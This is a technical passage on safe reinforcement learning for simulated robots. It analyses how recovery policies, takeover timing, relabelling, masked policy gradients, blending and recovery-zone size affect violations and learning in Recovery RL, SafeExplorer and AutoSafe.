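| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, image input | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot, image input | 0% | not run |

The maze figures are rough, with standard errors of up to 16 percentage points.

Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that in most tasks Recovery RL predicts violations it then can't prevent. They find this encouraging, because where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could call a human supervisor instead. But they also note that these figures count violations caused by late alarms as failures of the recovery policy. For example, if the recovery policy took over 30 m from the wall and the car crashed, the crash would count as a violation under its control, even though a human driver who took over at 30 m would crash too.

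If the critic detects a danger at all, the recovery policy will usually be in control when the violation occurs. In block lifting with model-free recovery, γ is 0.75 and ε is 0.25. One step before a certain violation, the correct score is 0.75, so the task policy keeps control only if the critic returns a third of that or less. The 95% share is therefore good evidence that the critic rarely missed a danger completely, but weak evidence about whether it detected dangers early enough. On the physical robot, where γ is 0.55 and ε is 0.05, the critic must have given the last action before each collision less than a tenth of the correct score for a certain collision.

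The share also depends on how many violations the recovery policy prevents. Suppose an agent gets into danger 100 times, and the critic misses 20 of these cases, all of which end in violations. If the recovery policy fails in 30% of the other 80, it is in control at 24 of 44 violations, or 55%. If it fails in 9%, it is in control at about 7 of 27, or roughly a quarter. The low share for model-based recovery in the moving-obstacle task could therefore mean that this version recovers more often. A high share doesn't prove that recovery is poor, since model-based recovery had a 98% share in ordinary block lifting and the fewest violations of all the methods compared.

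### Restarting from the takeover

A restart test can separate late takeovers from failed recoveries. The tester saves the complete state of the simulation at the last takeover before the violation, restarts from there, and asks two questions:

1. Can any policy avoid a violation from this state?
2. Can this recovery policy avoid one if it keeps control?

Restarting from the state where the recovery policy took over helps identify the cause of a violation. If no policy can avoid a violation from that state, the takeover came too late, whether because of the discount factor γ, the risk threshold ε or an error in the critic. If some policy can avoid a violation but the recovery policy cannot, the recovery failed. If the recovery policy avoids a violation after the restart, the original violation had another cause, such as a random disturbance or an early return of control to the task policy.

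Suppose the car's recovery policy has learned to brake at only 4 m/s² and takes over 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Its speed v at the wall follows from

v² = 20² − 2·4·45 = 40, so v ≈ 6.3 m/s

Braking at the full 5 m/s² would have stopped the car in 40 m, with 5 m to spare. The table shows the results of the test at three takeover distances.

| Takeover distance | Braking at 5 m/s² | This recovery policy (4 m/s²) | Result of the test |
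| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 m | stops 15 m from the wall | stops 5 m from the wall | successful recovery |
| 45 m | stops 5 m from the wall | hits the wall at 6.3 m/s | failed recovery |
| 35 m | hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | hits the wall at 11.0 m/s | late takeover |

In Thananjeyan and colleagues' breakdown, the crashes from 45 m and 35 m would look the same, but they need different repairs. No amount of training would let the recovery policy stop the car from 35 m, so the zone has to start earlier. For the crash from 45 m, the designer can either train the policy to brake harder or move the edge of the zone out to 50 m. A failed recovery therefore also suggests that the zone is too small for this particular recovery policy.

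Goodall and Belardinelli provide the formal basis for the test. They define S(π, ε) as the set of states from which policy π has a probability below ε of ever violating the constraint, and S\*(ε) as the set of states from which the best available policy does. For every policy,

S(π, ε) ⊆ S\*(ε)

The test checks which of these two sets contain the takeover state. A failed recovery starts inside S\*(ε) but outside the set for the trained recovery policy. Because the definitions use probabilities, when outcomes are random the tester has to restart from the takeover state many times and compare the share of runs that end in a violation with ε.

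It is much harder to establish whether any policy could survive than whether a given policy does. For the car, a formula gives the answer. In a small grid world with known probabilities, a computer can calculate it exactly, as in the exact version of RECREG. For a simulated robot, a planner can search for a way out. If it finds one, the state was recoverable, but if it finds none, the state may still be recoverable by a manoeuvre the planner never tried.

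The tester also needs to define success, since a robot that is still upright when the test ends may be about to fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a stricter criterion: the backup policy must return the system within N steps to a region where it is known to remain safe. The paper illustrates this with two paths that start outside that region without violating the constraint. The backup policy brings one back, and the other ends in a violation.

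On a physical robot, an exact restart is usually impossible. Someone would have to reproduce the joint speeds and contact forces at the moment of takeover, and each failed attempt would cause another accident.

### Why recovery policies fail

In Recovery RL, a single error in the critic can both delay the takeover and lead the recovery policy to choose a bad action. If the critic underestimates the risk of steering left, the task policy can steer left without triggering a takeover, and after a takeover the recovery policy tends to steer left too.

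Shithil and Liu also train SEVI's recovery policy on the critic's risk score, with a reward of −Q(s,a). The reward doesn't include the critic's uncertainty, which only affects when the recovery policy takes over. An action with a low risk score therefore earns a high reward even if the critic was trained on almost no data about it.

Keeping the recovery policy close to the human demonstrations makes it less likely to choose an action that appears safe only because the critic was never trained on its result, but it also makes the policy depend on what the operators demonstrated. Shithil and Liu trained the policy entirely offline because it acts close to failure, where trial and error on a real robot could cause damage. They did not optimise it for small or efficient corrections.

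One experiment on the USB task varied the recovery behaviour and the takeover rule separately. It compared two recovery behaviours, Hit-and-Recover and Stuck-and-Recover, with and without the uncertainty rule. Without the rule, the robot had 32 unsafe events with one behaviour and 33 with the other. With the rule, it had 16 and 15. The timing of the takeover evidently mattered far more than which of the two behaviours the recovery policy used. Both behaviours may have been about equally good, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a poor recovery policy would have been harmless.

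A recovery policy can also fail in states that its training did not include. In Recovery RL's navigation tasks, the offline data came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, but a task policy can approach danger in many other ways. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a training objective that keeps the model-free recovery policy from exploring widely. This is sensible near an obstacle, but it gives the policy little experience of alternatives.

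To cover more situations, Daneshmand and colleagues started each attempt in training SafeExplorer's recovery policies with random joint positions, body heights and tilts, including positions close to a fall. But the two four-legged robots always started face up, and all the robots started almost at rest. During task training, a robot may be face down or moving fast when the recovery policy takes over.

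Finally, the recovery policy may apply too little force. The recovery policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, received a penalty for large control signals during training. Daneshmand and colleagues think the penalty kept it from making the strong corrections needed to balance in three dimensions. They did not check whether longer training would have helped, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

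A recovery policy that has learned to use little force is different from one that physically cannot use more. If the car's brakes could deliver no more than 4 m/s², no policy could stop it in time from 45 m away, and the restart test would classify the crash as a late takeover. Ant's motors could presumably have produced more torque than the recovery policy used, so a better policy might have prevented some of Ant's falls.

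### Why planning ahead may help

In block lifting, Recovery RL did much better with model-based recovery than with model-free recovery. Thananjeyan and colleagues hypothesize that the model-based version compensates better for errors in the critic.

The two versions use the critic differently. The model-free policy looks for the action with the lowest score in the current state, so one wrong score can mislead it. The model-based policy predicts the next states ŝ and chooses the sequence of actions that minimises

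Q(ŝ₀,a₀) + Q(ŝ₁,a₁) + … + Q(ŝ_H,a_H)

The agent executes the first action and then plans again. In block lifting, H is 15, so each total contains 16 scores. If the errors in those scores were independent and typically 0.1 in size, the error in their average would typically be 0.1/√16 = 0.025. But a critic tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so the benefit is smaller. Planning also adds information, because the model uses every recorded step, including the great majority without a violation, to learn how the blocks and gripper move.

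However, the search for low predicted risk still favours underestimates, and a planner that compares hundreds of sequences has many to choose from.

The two versions also used different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Model-free recovery used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, which gives 4.8 steps of warning for a violation that is certain to happen. Model-based recovery used γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, which gives 6.5 steps, so some of the improvement may come from earlier takeovers. But for a violation with a 40% chance, the model-free version has more warning (1.6 steps against 0.8). Running both versions with the same settings, or restarting both from the same takeover states, would show how much planning contributes.

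### How often SafeExplorer's recoveries fail

Daneshmand and colleagues ran much of the restart test for SafeExplorer. The system uses a hand-set limit on how far the robot's height and tilt may deviate, instead of a safety critic. Its recovery policy learned to stay upright before task training began and did not change afterwards. Critic errors therefore cannot explain the policy's failures, but the hand-set limit can still cause a late takeover.

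For one training run per robot, the researchers saved the state at every takeover, restarted the recovery policy from each saved state, and recorded whether the robot fell before the recovery was complete. HalfCheetah is a simulated runner that moves only in a vertical plane, and Go1 is a simulation of a commercial four-legged robot. The third row of the table is calculated from the second on the assumption that failures are independent.

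| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeovers replayed | 80,546 | 16,366 | 94,212 |
| Failed recoveries | 0.21% | 8.72% | at most 2.96% |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten takeovers | 2% | 60% | up to 26% |
| Average length of a recovery | 0.25 s | 8 s | about 0.2 s |

An agent that is still learning can need many recoveries, so even a failure rate of 8.72% can lead to repeated failures. Ant's recoveries also took far longer than those of the other robots.

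The replays show only whether this recovery policy survives. Some of Ant's failed recoveries may have started in dead ends, where no policy could have prevented a fall.

The failure rate also depends on the task policy, which determines the states in which takeovers happen. The researchers repeated the replays for a variant of SafeExplorer whose task policy does not learn from recoveries. The recovery policy was the same, but on Ant it failed in 29.6% of cases, more than three times as often as in SafeExplorer itself. On HalfCheetah and Go1, the two variants had almost the same failure rates. Each combination was run only once, so the size of the difference on Ant is uncertain, but it is too large to come from the sampling of takeover states within a run.

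### Learning only from successful recoveries

Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle of failed recoveries on Ant. The task policy relies on the recovery policy and keeps returning to the same dangerous states, where recovery often fails. When it fails, the robot falls and the episode ends before the task policy has learned to balance, so the next episode repeats the pattern. In one variant, the robot briefly learned to balance, but the recovery policy stayed in control on nearly every step throughout training.

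SafeExplorer breaks the cycle by having the task policy imitate recoveries that worked. A recovery counts as successful if the robot returns to the safe region and as failed if the episode ends first. The training objective then includes an extra loss:

−(λ/N) · Σ w · log π(a_rec | s)

The sum runs over the N steps on which the recovery policy acted. π(a_rec | s) is the probability density that the task policy assigns to the recovery policy's action a_rec in state s, and λ is the weight of the extra loss. The factor w is 1 for steps in a successful recovery and 0 for steps in a failed one. Minimising the loss makes the task policy more likely to choose the actions that led back to safety, while failed recoveries have no effect on it.

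The table gives average results on Ant. All methods use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and all except the first use the same recovery policy. The soft rule replaces w with the change in estimated value over the recovery, which can be negative.

| Training method | Reward | Falls in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recovery policy | 259 | 37,600 |
| Takeovers, with Recovery RL's relabelling | 76 | 51,987 |
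| Same, with a penalty for each recovery step | 70 | 55,202 |
| SafeExplorer without imitation | 174 | 35,481 |
| SafeExplorer with the soft rule | 663 | 11,745 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

The robot fell more often with the relabelling methods than with no recovery policy. These experiments use SafeExplorer's distance limit instead of a learned critic, and a different learning algorithm, so they do not test the original Recovery RL.

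SafeExplorer without imitation already includes the method's correction to the policy gradient, so most of the improvement on Ant must come from imitation. The evidence for ignoring failed recoveries is less direct, since the table has no method that imitates every recovery equally. The closest is the soft rule, which pushes the task policy away from the recovery policy's actions after a failed recovery. Daneshmand and colleagues consider this signal too noisy to help. Even the best available action can come too late to prevent a fall, so a failed recovery is weak evidence that the action was wrong.

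The weight of the imitation loss, λ, also affects both falls and reward. In a separate set of runs on Ant, the default λ of 0.001 led to 423 falls on average. Raising it to 0.1 reduced falls to 168, but the reward dropped from 2,936 to 2,136. At 1, the robot fell 7,738 times and its reward was 1,010. The recovery policy can only keep the robot upright, so a task policy that copies it too closely will not learn to run.

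By the end of training, SafeExplorer hardly needed the recovery policy on Ant. When the researchers tested the task policy alone, it earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while a policy trained without recovery earned 299 with 939 falls. On Go1, the task policy still partly depended on the recovery policy, which acted on about 5% of steps at the end of training.

The robots also fell while learning to recover. Before task training began, HalfCheetah fell 168 times, Ant 17,723 times and Go1 5,469 times. Compared with PPO without recovery, SafeExplorer reduced falls during task training by factors of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. Including the falls from recovery training in a single run's total lowers these factors to 21.3 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Ant and 2.8 on Go1. Sharing one recovery policy across several training runs lowers the average number of recovery-training falls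 per run, and a designer may be able to do the recovery training in simulation or in a protective rig. But all of SafeExplorer's experiments are simulated, so none of these reductions has been shown on a physical robot.

### When a recovery policy is worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues tested how good a recovery policy has to be on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls quickly. They changed only the recovery policy, keeping the safe region and the training method fixed. Before task training, they tested each recovery policy from dangerous states, and the catch rate in the table is the share of those states from which it saved the walker. Each row averages ten runs of 8 million steps.

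| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls by a factor of almost four but also reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two policies led to about three times as many falls as training without recovery, and the walker learned almost nothing. Even a policy that saved the walker in 72% of dangerous cases was worse than having no recovery policy.

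The catch rate measures only what happens in a single emergency. During training, a weak recovery policy can prevent the task policy from learning to walk, much as it did on Ant, and a walker that never learns keeps having emergencies. Every fall also starts a new episode. With the 72% policy, the walker fell once every 67 steps on average, compared with once every 211 steps without recovery, so it had far more chances to fall in the same 8 million steps.

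The difference between the 72% and 58% policies was within the variation between runs. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the effect as a cliff rather than a gradual decline. With only three recovery policies, the cliff can be located only roughly. For this walker and safe region, it seems to lie between 72% and 97%.

They recommend measuring the catch rate before spending any time on task training:

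1. Let the robot move without a recovery policy and save its state each time it crosses the intended limit of the safe region.
2. Check that these states are dangerous. On Walker2D, between 88% and 97% of them led to a fall within about 15 to 20 steps if nothing intervened.
3. Restart the candidate recovery policy from 200 of these states.
4. Calculate the share in which it returns the robot to the safe region before a fall.

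On Walker2D, this catch rate predicted how well the recovery policies performed during task training, but the reward they earned in their own training did not.

The catch rate is a stricter measure than the survival rates from the replays on Ant, HalfCheetah and Go1, because those replays included every takeover, even ones where the robot might have stayed upright without help. Ant's 91.3% survival rate therefore can't be compared with the 97% catch rate on Walker2D. With a sample of 200 states, a catch rate of 72% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

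The recovery policy can only help if it takes over, so a high catch rate does not guarantee few falls. On Walker2D, the best recovery policy had a catch rate of at least 96% at every distance tested, but with an earlier distance limit, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never acted.

The test also uses states from a walker without a recovery policy, and the task policy may later cross the limit in different positions and at different speeds. The Ant replays suggest that these differences can change the failure rate by a factor of three. A designer could therefore repeat the test during training with states saved at recent takeovers.

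## What frequent takeovers do to learning

Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The task policy proposes to hold that speed, but the recovery policy takes over and brakes, so the car earns little reward for progress. To learn from this step, the algorithm has to attribute the outcome either to the action the task policy proposed or to the braking that replaced it. Takeovers therefore distort what the task policy learns from the states it visits, and also keep it from visiting others.

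### Which action gets the credit

The most literal record pairs the outcome with braking, the executed action. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that this record trains the task policy poorly. It shows what happens after braking at 45 m, but not what happens when the task policy proposes holding the speed there. The only data on holding the speed comes from further out, where doing so earned full reward, so the task policy may keep proposing it at 45 m.

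Recovery RL therefore relabels the step: it stores the outcome with the proposed action. In the relabelled data, holding the speed at 45 m leads to hard braking and little reward, and the task policy can learn to propose something else. This amounts to training the task policy in an altered environment, where the next state follows

P′(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) if Q(s,a) ≤ ε

P′(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a_rec) if Q(s,a) > ε

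P describes how the real system moves, and a_rec is the recovery policy's action. In the altered environment, the agent can still choose a blocked action, but it has the same effect as a_rec.

When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling on the block-lifting task, the agent rarely lifted the block. They ran this ablation on only one task, so it does not show how much relabelling matters where takeovers are rarer.

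Relabelling has a drawback. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that many different proposals now lead to the same outcome. At 45 m, holding the speed, accelerating gently and accelerating hard all end in the same braking. The task policy therefore can't learn from the data to prefer the mildest of the three, even if that proposal is nearly slow enough to be allowed. The data also never show that holding the speed would end in a crash without the takeover, so what the task policy learns is valid only while the recovery policy stays in place.

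### An environment that changes during training

Recovery RL updates the safety critic and the recovery policy after every step, so the altered environment also changes, even within an episode, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. If both were frozen after pretraining, the task policy would face a fixed environment and standard reinforcement learning theory would apply. Any improvement in the altered environment would also improve the composite policy in the real one, because the rewards are the same.

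Relabelled data also goes out of date when the zone moves. Suppose the zone first starts 70 m from the wall. At 60 m, the task policy proposes holding its speed, the recovery policy brakes instead, and the memory records that holding speed there leads to braking. If the zone later shrinks to 50 m, holding speed at 60 m works, but the old record still discourages it. A record of the executed action would stay accurate, because braking at 60 m has the same effect as before.

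In Recovery RL, the task policy's memory holds up to a million steps, or 100,000 in the block-lifting tasks, so outdated records can stay in use for a long time. Even so, freezing the critic and the recovery policy made block lifting somewhat worse, which suggests that on that task, updating them helped more by improving the zone than it hurt by changing the environment.

### Off-policy and on-policy learning

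Relabelling suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from steps recorded under any policy. Recovery RL trains its task policy with one such algorithm, SAC, which estimates the value of each action from records of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A relabelled step is a valid record of this kind from the altered environment, as long as the recovery zone has not changed since the step was recorded.

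PPO, the algorithm behind SafeExplorer, is on-policy, which means it learns from data that the current policy has just produced. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. For each recorded action, PPO computes the score, ∇ log π(a|s), which is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely. It then multiplies the score by how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

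Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabelling biases this kind of update, because a different policy produced the outcome of the recovery step. If the recovery policy brakes and the outcome is good, the update makes the task policy more likely to hold the speed, because that is the action it had proposed.

But whether this produces a bias depends on what triggers the takeover and what the algorithm records. In SafeExplorer, the state alone triggers a takeover, so an action proposed during a recovery doesn't affect the outcome. Actions drawn from the policy have an average score of zero, so the undeserved credit cancels out over many steps, and in a plain policy gradient the relabelled steps add noise but no bias. PPO reuses each batch ten times and limits large policy changes, so the cancellation may not be exact in practice. In Recovery RL, the proposed action does affect whether a takeover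 happens, and relabelling gives the correct policy gradient for the altered environment if the zone stays fixed.

The bias is much clearer when the update treats the recovery action as if the task policy had chosen it. Suppose the task policy draws its acceleration command from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the recovery policy always chooses −1. The score for the mean is (a − mean)/0.1², where a is the action. The task policy's own actions typically score about +10 or −10, and these scores cancel out on average. The recovery actions always score −100, so their scores don't cancel.

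The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the executed action. SafeExplorer's recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so it has no probability density and the ratio does not exist. If the recovery actions are random, the ratio exists but can vary enormously. Daneshmand and colleagues measured a variance up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than with their own method. Capping the ratio at 10 kept training stable enough to compare but reduced the reward on Ant by 40%.

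### SafeExplorer's masked gradient

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the sum of scores. The justification starts from the probability of a whole episode, which is a product of four kinds of factor:

1. the probability of the starting state;
2. the task policy's probability for each action it took inside the safe region;
3. the recovery policy's probability for each action it took outside;
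4. the probability of each next state, given the action.

Only the second kind depends on the task policy's parameters. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes every other term. The gradient of the composite policy's expected return is therefore

∇J = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(a|s) ]

where the sum runs only over steps on which the task policy acted, and R is the return of the whole episode, recoveries included. If the task policy steers the robot into a long recovery, the lower return still counts against the actions that led there.

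The proof requires that the recovery policy not depend on the task policy's parameters and that takeovers depend only on the state. Daneshmand and colleagues state that the proof does not cover takeovers triggered by the proposed action, as they are in Recovery RL. In that case, the chance of a takeover depends on the task policy, and masking would discard evidence about which proposed actions cause takeovers.

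The masked gradient also improves the composite policy, but the task policy may still do badly on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between the two policies' returns in terms of the share of time the task policy would spend outside the safe region if left alone. With their reward discount factor of 0.99, the bound is useful only if that share is below 1%.

### What masking adds

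The table shows average reward, with falls during training in brackets. The analytic value replaces the learned estimate of future reward during a recovery. Recovery steps earn no reward in training, so the value at takeover is the discounted value of the state where the task policy regains control, or the discounted final reward if the robot falls. Discounting over an average recovery reduces this value by 5% on HalfCheetah (5 steps) and by 80% on Ant (159 steps). Imitation means copying only successful recoveries.

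| Training update | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed record, no mask | 4,884 (165) | 1,364 (4,505) | 6,004 (2,844) |
| Mask alone | 1,982 (306) | 222 (50,011) | 4,374 (972) |
| Mask and analytic value | 2,608 (243) | 460 (30,321) | 4,641 (1,436) |
| Mask and imitation | 4,278 (72) | 2,866 (662) | 5,049 (626) |
| Mask, analytic value and imitation (SafeExplorer) | 3,855 (15) | 2,698 (866) | 5,509 (830) |
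| Analytic value, no mask | −552 (5,267) | 382 (13,655) | 193 (117,340) |
| Imitation, no mask | −233 (6,621) | 395 (24,584) | 86 (102,435) |

The figures for the mask alone average five runs and the others ten, from several separate batches.

Masking alone gave lower reward than the mixed record in all three tasks and reduced falls only on Go1. However, the mixed record is an odd baseline because it computes PPO's probability ratio from two different actions. PPO weights each step by the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. The mixed record uses the recovery action for the new probability and the task policy's own proposal for the old one. Recovery actions are very unlikely under the task policy, so the ratio is close to 0 and the recovery steps contribute almost nothing to the update, much as they would with a mask. PPO's clipping still allows small increases in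 the probability of recovery actions that turned out well, which may act as a weak form of imitation and help explain the higher reward on Ant.

The last two rows are a cleaner test because they differ from their masked counterparts only in the mask. Without it, agents learned almost nothing on HalfCheetah and Go1, and Go1 fell 82 and 164 times as often. The training loss reached about 10 million, compared with 0.001 in the masked runs. These two updates therefore needed masking to work, but on Ant, masking without imitation was far from enough.

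This table leaves out the method that Daneshmand and colleagues label "Recovery RL", the port to PPO with SafeExplorer's distance limit that did so badly on Ant. They chose that design so that only the handling of recovery steps would vary. The task policy in the original algorithm can learn from relabelled data which proposals cause a takeover, but in the port every proposal outside the safe region has the same effect, so the policy can learn nothing about those proposals from relabelling. The port's results are therefore evidence against using relabelling in this way with PPO, not against the original algorithm.

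### Replacing takeovers with gradual blending

Cao and colleagues avoid the question of credit by letting the task policy influence the executed action almost everywhere. Their method, AutoSafe, uses the blending rule introduced earlier, with weight β on the recovery action and 1 − β on the task action. The weight depends on d, the remaining safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

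β = (exp(κ(1 − d)) − 1) / (exp(κ) − 1)

The sharpness κ is learned and can range from 1 to 25. Halfway to the boundary, β is 0.38 if κ is 1 and practically 0 if κ is 25. At the boundary, β is 1 regardless of κ, so the recovery policy has full control. A small change in the task action changes the executed action by 1 − β times as much, which gives the task policy a signal for how to improve. After a hard takeover, the same change has no effect. Blending also reduces random exploration near the boundary. At β = 0.5, the variance of the executed action is a quarter of the task policy's.

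The comparison method, SimplexRL, uses the same recovery policy and safety measure but switches completely at the boundary. Both methods use SAC and take their safe region from a simplified model of the system. Because neither learns this region, errors in a safety critic cannot explain any difference between them.

Cao and colleagues used a cart that balances a pole to test how disagreement between the two policies affects learning. The recovery policy steered the cart towards position 0, while the task policy had to reach 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With hard takeovers, the error of the critic, which estimates future reward, rose faster when the two policies' targets were farther apart. The intervention rate fell at first, but for the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 m it levelled off after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the recovery policy's weight kept falling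 for all three targets.

Cao and colleagues conclude that frequent takeovers make the critic unreliable, which stops the task policy from improving. The timing is consistent with this, but causation could also run the other way, since a task policy with a poor critic would cause more takeovers. They attribute the rising error to sudden shifts in the recorded actions from one policy's to the other's. If the baseline stored executed actions, as this suggests, relabelling might have removed part of the problem.

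### A misplaced zone or hard switching?

Cao and colleagues also varied the safety margin at which the recovery policy gets full control. A larger margin means a larger recovery zone, and at a margin of 1 the recovery policy is always in control. The table gives the average return over five runs.

| Margin | CartPole, hard | CartPole, blended | Quadrotor, hard | Quadrotor, blended | Quadruped, hard | Quadruped, blended |
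| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 385 | 478 | 143 | 498 | 1,559 | 3,485 |
| 0.25 | 396 | 477 | 14 | 564 | 2,073 | 2,550 |
| 0.5 | 419 | 475 | 18 | 741 | 1,881 | 2,015 |
| 0.75 | 431 | 469 | 23 | 694 | 1,970 | 1,479 |
| 1 | 304 | 304 | 11 | 10 | 1,417 | 1,417 |

The best evidence that hard switching itself does harm comes from the quadrotor, a simulated drone that has to fly to a goal. At a margin of 0.75, neither method violated the constraint, but the return was 23 with hard takeovers and 694 with blending. The region was safe and left enough room for the task, so a misplaced boundary cannot explain the difference.

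The placement of the zone's boundary also affected the results. On CartPole, a larger zone improved the return with hard takeovers and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 128 to 2. On the quadruped, a walking robot that makes a delivery over uneven ground, the better method depended on the margin. In a fourth task, controlling blood glucose with insulin, hard takeovers did slightly better at every margin. Hard takeovers are therefore not always harmful, even with the same boundary.

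Blending also changes where the recovery policy intervenes, because the policy starts to act before the boundary, at a distance that is learned. When Cao and colleagues replaced the learned sharpness with fixed schedules, performance was similar on every task except the quadrotor. Blending helped most on the quadrotor, so some of its benefit there may have come from intervening in better places rather than from the smooth transition.

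Blending is not safe by itself either. AdaLam, an earlier method that adjusts the weight to maximise reward and does not enforce a boundary, averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor, compared with 2,437 for SAC without any protection. AutoSafe's boundary came from a model, and none of these experiments combined blending with a learned recovery zone. If a learned critic missed a danger, β would stay near 0 and the task policy would run into the danger, as it would with a hard switch.

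## Experiments that vary the size of the zone

A method that replaces the critic usually changes both the size and the shape of the zone, so comparing methods doesn't isolate the effect of size. SafeExplorer allows a cleaner test because Daneshmand and colleagues set its safe region by hand, which rules out critic errors as the cause of a difference between two settings. They varied the trigger radius, the distance from the upright pose at which the recovery policy takes over. A larger radius means a smaller recovery zone.

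### Four constant radii

Daneshmand and colleagues trained three simulated robots with the radius fixed at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a maximum chosen for each robot. They ran each setting ten times and changed nothing else. The table gives the average reward, with falls during training in brackets.

| Radius, share of maximum | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (largest zone) | 3,053 (1,400) | 990 (4) | 2,852 (2,010) |
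| 50% | 2,272 (3,487) | 1,322 (8,233) | 5,409 (390) |
| 75% | 3,154 (5,038) | 724 (17,854) | 5,558 (813) |
| 100% (smallest zone) | 3,904 (3,746), no takeovers | 469 (25,700) | 5,817 (1,466) |

The bottom HalfCheetah cell shows ordinary PPO without recovery, not the effect of a small zone, because the recovery policy never acted in any of the ten runs. HalfCheetah's distance combines its height error in metres with its pitch in radians, and the robot counts as fallen when its height error exceeds 0.5 or its pitch exceeds 1.57. The largest distance it can reach without falling is therefore √(0.5² + 1.57²), or about 1.65, which is less than the full radius of 2.0.

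Takeovers happened at every radius on both Ant and Go1. Ant fell more often each time the zone shrank, while Go1 fell least with a zone of intermediate size.

### Safe but unproductive on Ant

With the largest zone, Ant fell only 4 times in 8 million steps, but it almost certainly learned to stand still. The robot earns 1 point for each step it has not fallen, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so standing still throughout would earn 1,000 points minus small penalties for effort and contact. The measured reward was 990, with a standard deviation of only 2 across the ten runs. Daneshmand and colleagues call this setting very safe but useless.

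The distance formula may explain why the smaller zones led to so many falls. On Ant, it gives almost no weight to orientation (turning the robot onto its side adds about 0.014), so in practice height alone triggers a takeover. The nominal height is 0.75 m, and the robot counts as fallen below 0.30 m. At the four radii, the recovery policy takes over when the body has sunk to 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 or 0.35 m. With the smallest zone, it has 5 cm left in which to stop the fall. Late takeovers are therefore a likely cause of the 25,700 falls, but this is an inference from the formula, and nobody replayed the takeovers at each radius.

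No constant radius worked well on Ant. The 50% setting had the highest average reward, but its standard deviation was 616, so some runs probably learned to move and others did not. At 75% and 100%, the robot received less reward than it would have by standing still.

### More takeovers, more falls on Go1

On Go1, the robot fell most often and earned the least reward with the largest of the four zones. It fell five times as often as at the 50% radius and earned about half as much reward.

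Daneshmand and colleagues do not explain this result, but they note elsewhere that Go1's gait cannot stay inside a tight safe region. The 25% radius is 0.0375, which allows about 2 degrees of tilt or a height error of less than 4 cm. Ordinary walking would exceed that limit repeatedly. Each takeover carries some risk, since even Go1's fairly reliable recovery policy failed in up to 3% of the takeovers replayed from another training run. At a failure rate of 3%, one takeover about every 240 steps would produce 2,010 falls in 16 million steps.

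Frequent takeovers also seem to have kept the robot from learning to walk. Go1's reward depends mainly on how closely it follows a randomly chosen velocity command, and many commands are slow. By the reward formula, a robot that stood still would earn roughly 4,700 per episode before costs. With the largest zone, Go1 earned 2,852, although only about one episode in eight ended in a fall. It apparently neither walked well nor stood still, as one would expect if two controllers kept interrupting each other.

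The individual takeovers may also have been harder to handle, because they came mid-stride while the recovery policy had trained starting from near rest. Counting takeovers at each radius and replaying them would show whether their number or their difficulty mattered more.

The increase in falls from 50% to 100% probably has another cause. Go1 counts as fallen when its body drops below 0.22 m, only 8 cm under the nominal height of 0.30 m. At the 50% radius (0.075), a level robot that sinks triggers a takeover half a centimetre before it counts as fallen. At 75% and 100%, it counts as fallen before the recovery policy takes over. A tilting robot triggers a takeover at about 9 degrees even with the smallest zone, and it counts as fallen only at 60 degrees. The smaller zones may therefore have covered tilting but not sinking.

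A single radius can therefore allow plenty of room in one direction and be useless in another. Daneshmand and colleagues addressed this on Walker2D, the two-legged walker, by dividing each part of the distance by its value at a fall, so that a height error or a tilt reaches 1 exactly when the walker counts as fallen.

### Starting with a large zone and shrinking it

SafeExplorer normally uses a schedule instead of a constant radius. At training update u out of N, the radius is

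d = d₀ + ((u − 1)/N) · d_max

The starting radius d₀ is 0.01 on HalfCheetah and Ant and 0.05 on Go1, and d_max is each robot's maximum from the sweep. At first, the recovery policy on Ant therefore takes over when the body is only 1 cm too high or too low, and the zone then shrinks steadily.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward with the schedule | 3,855 | 2,698 | 5,509 |
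| Falls with the schedule | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Average intervention rate over training | 8% | 28% | 13% |

On Ant, the schedule earned twice as much reward as the best constant radius. It passed through all four constant radii, including the one that led to 25,700 falls, so the order of the radii must matter.

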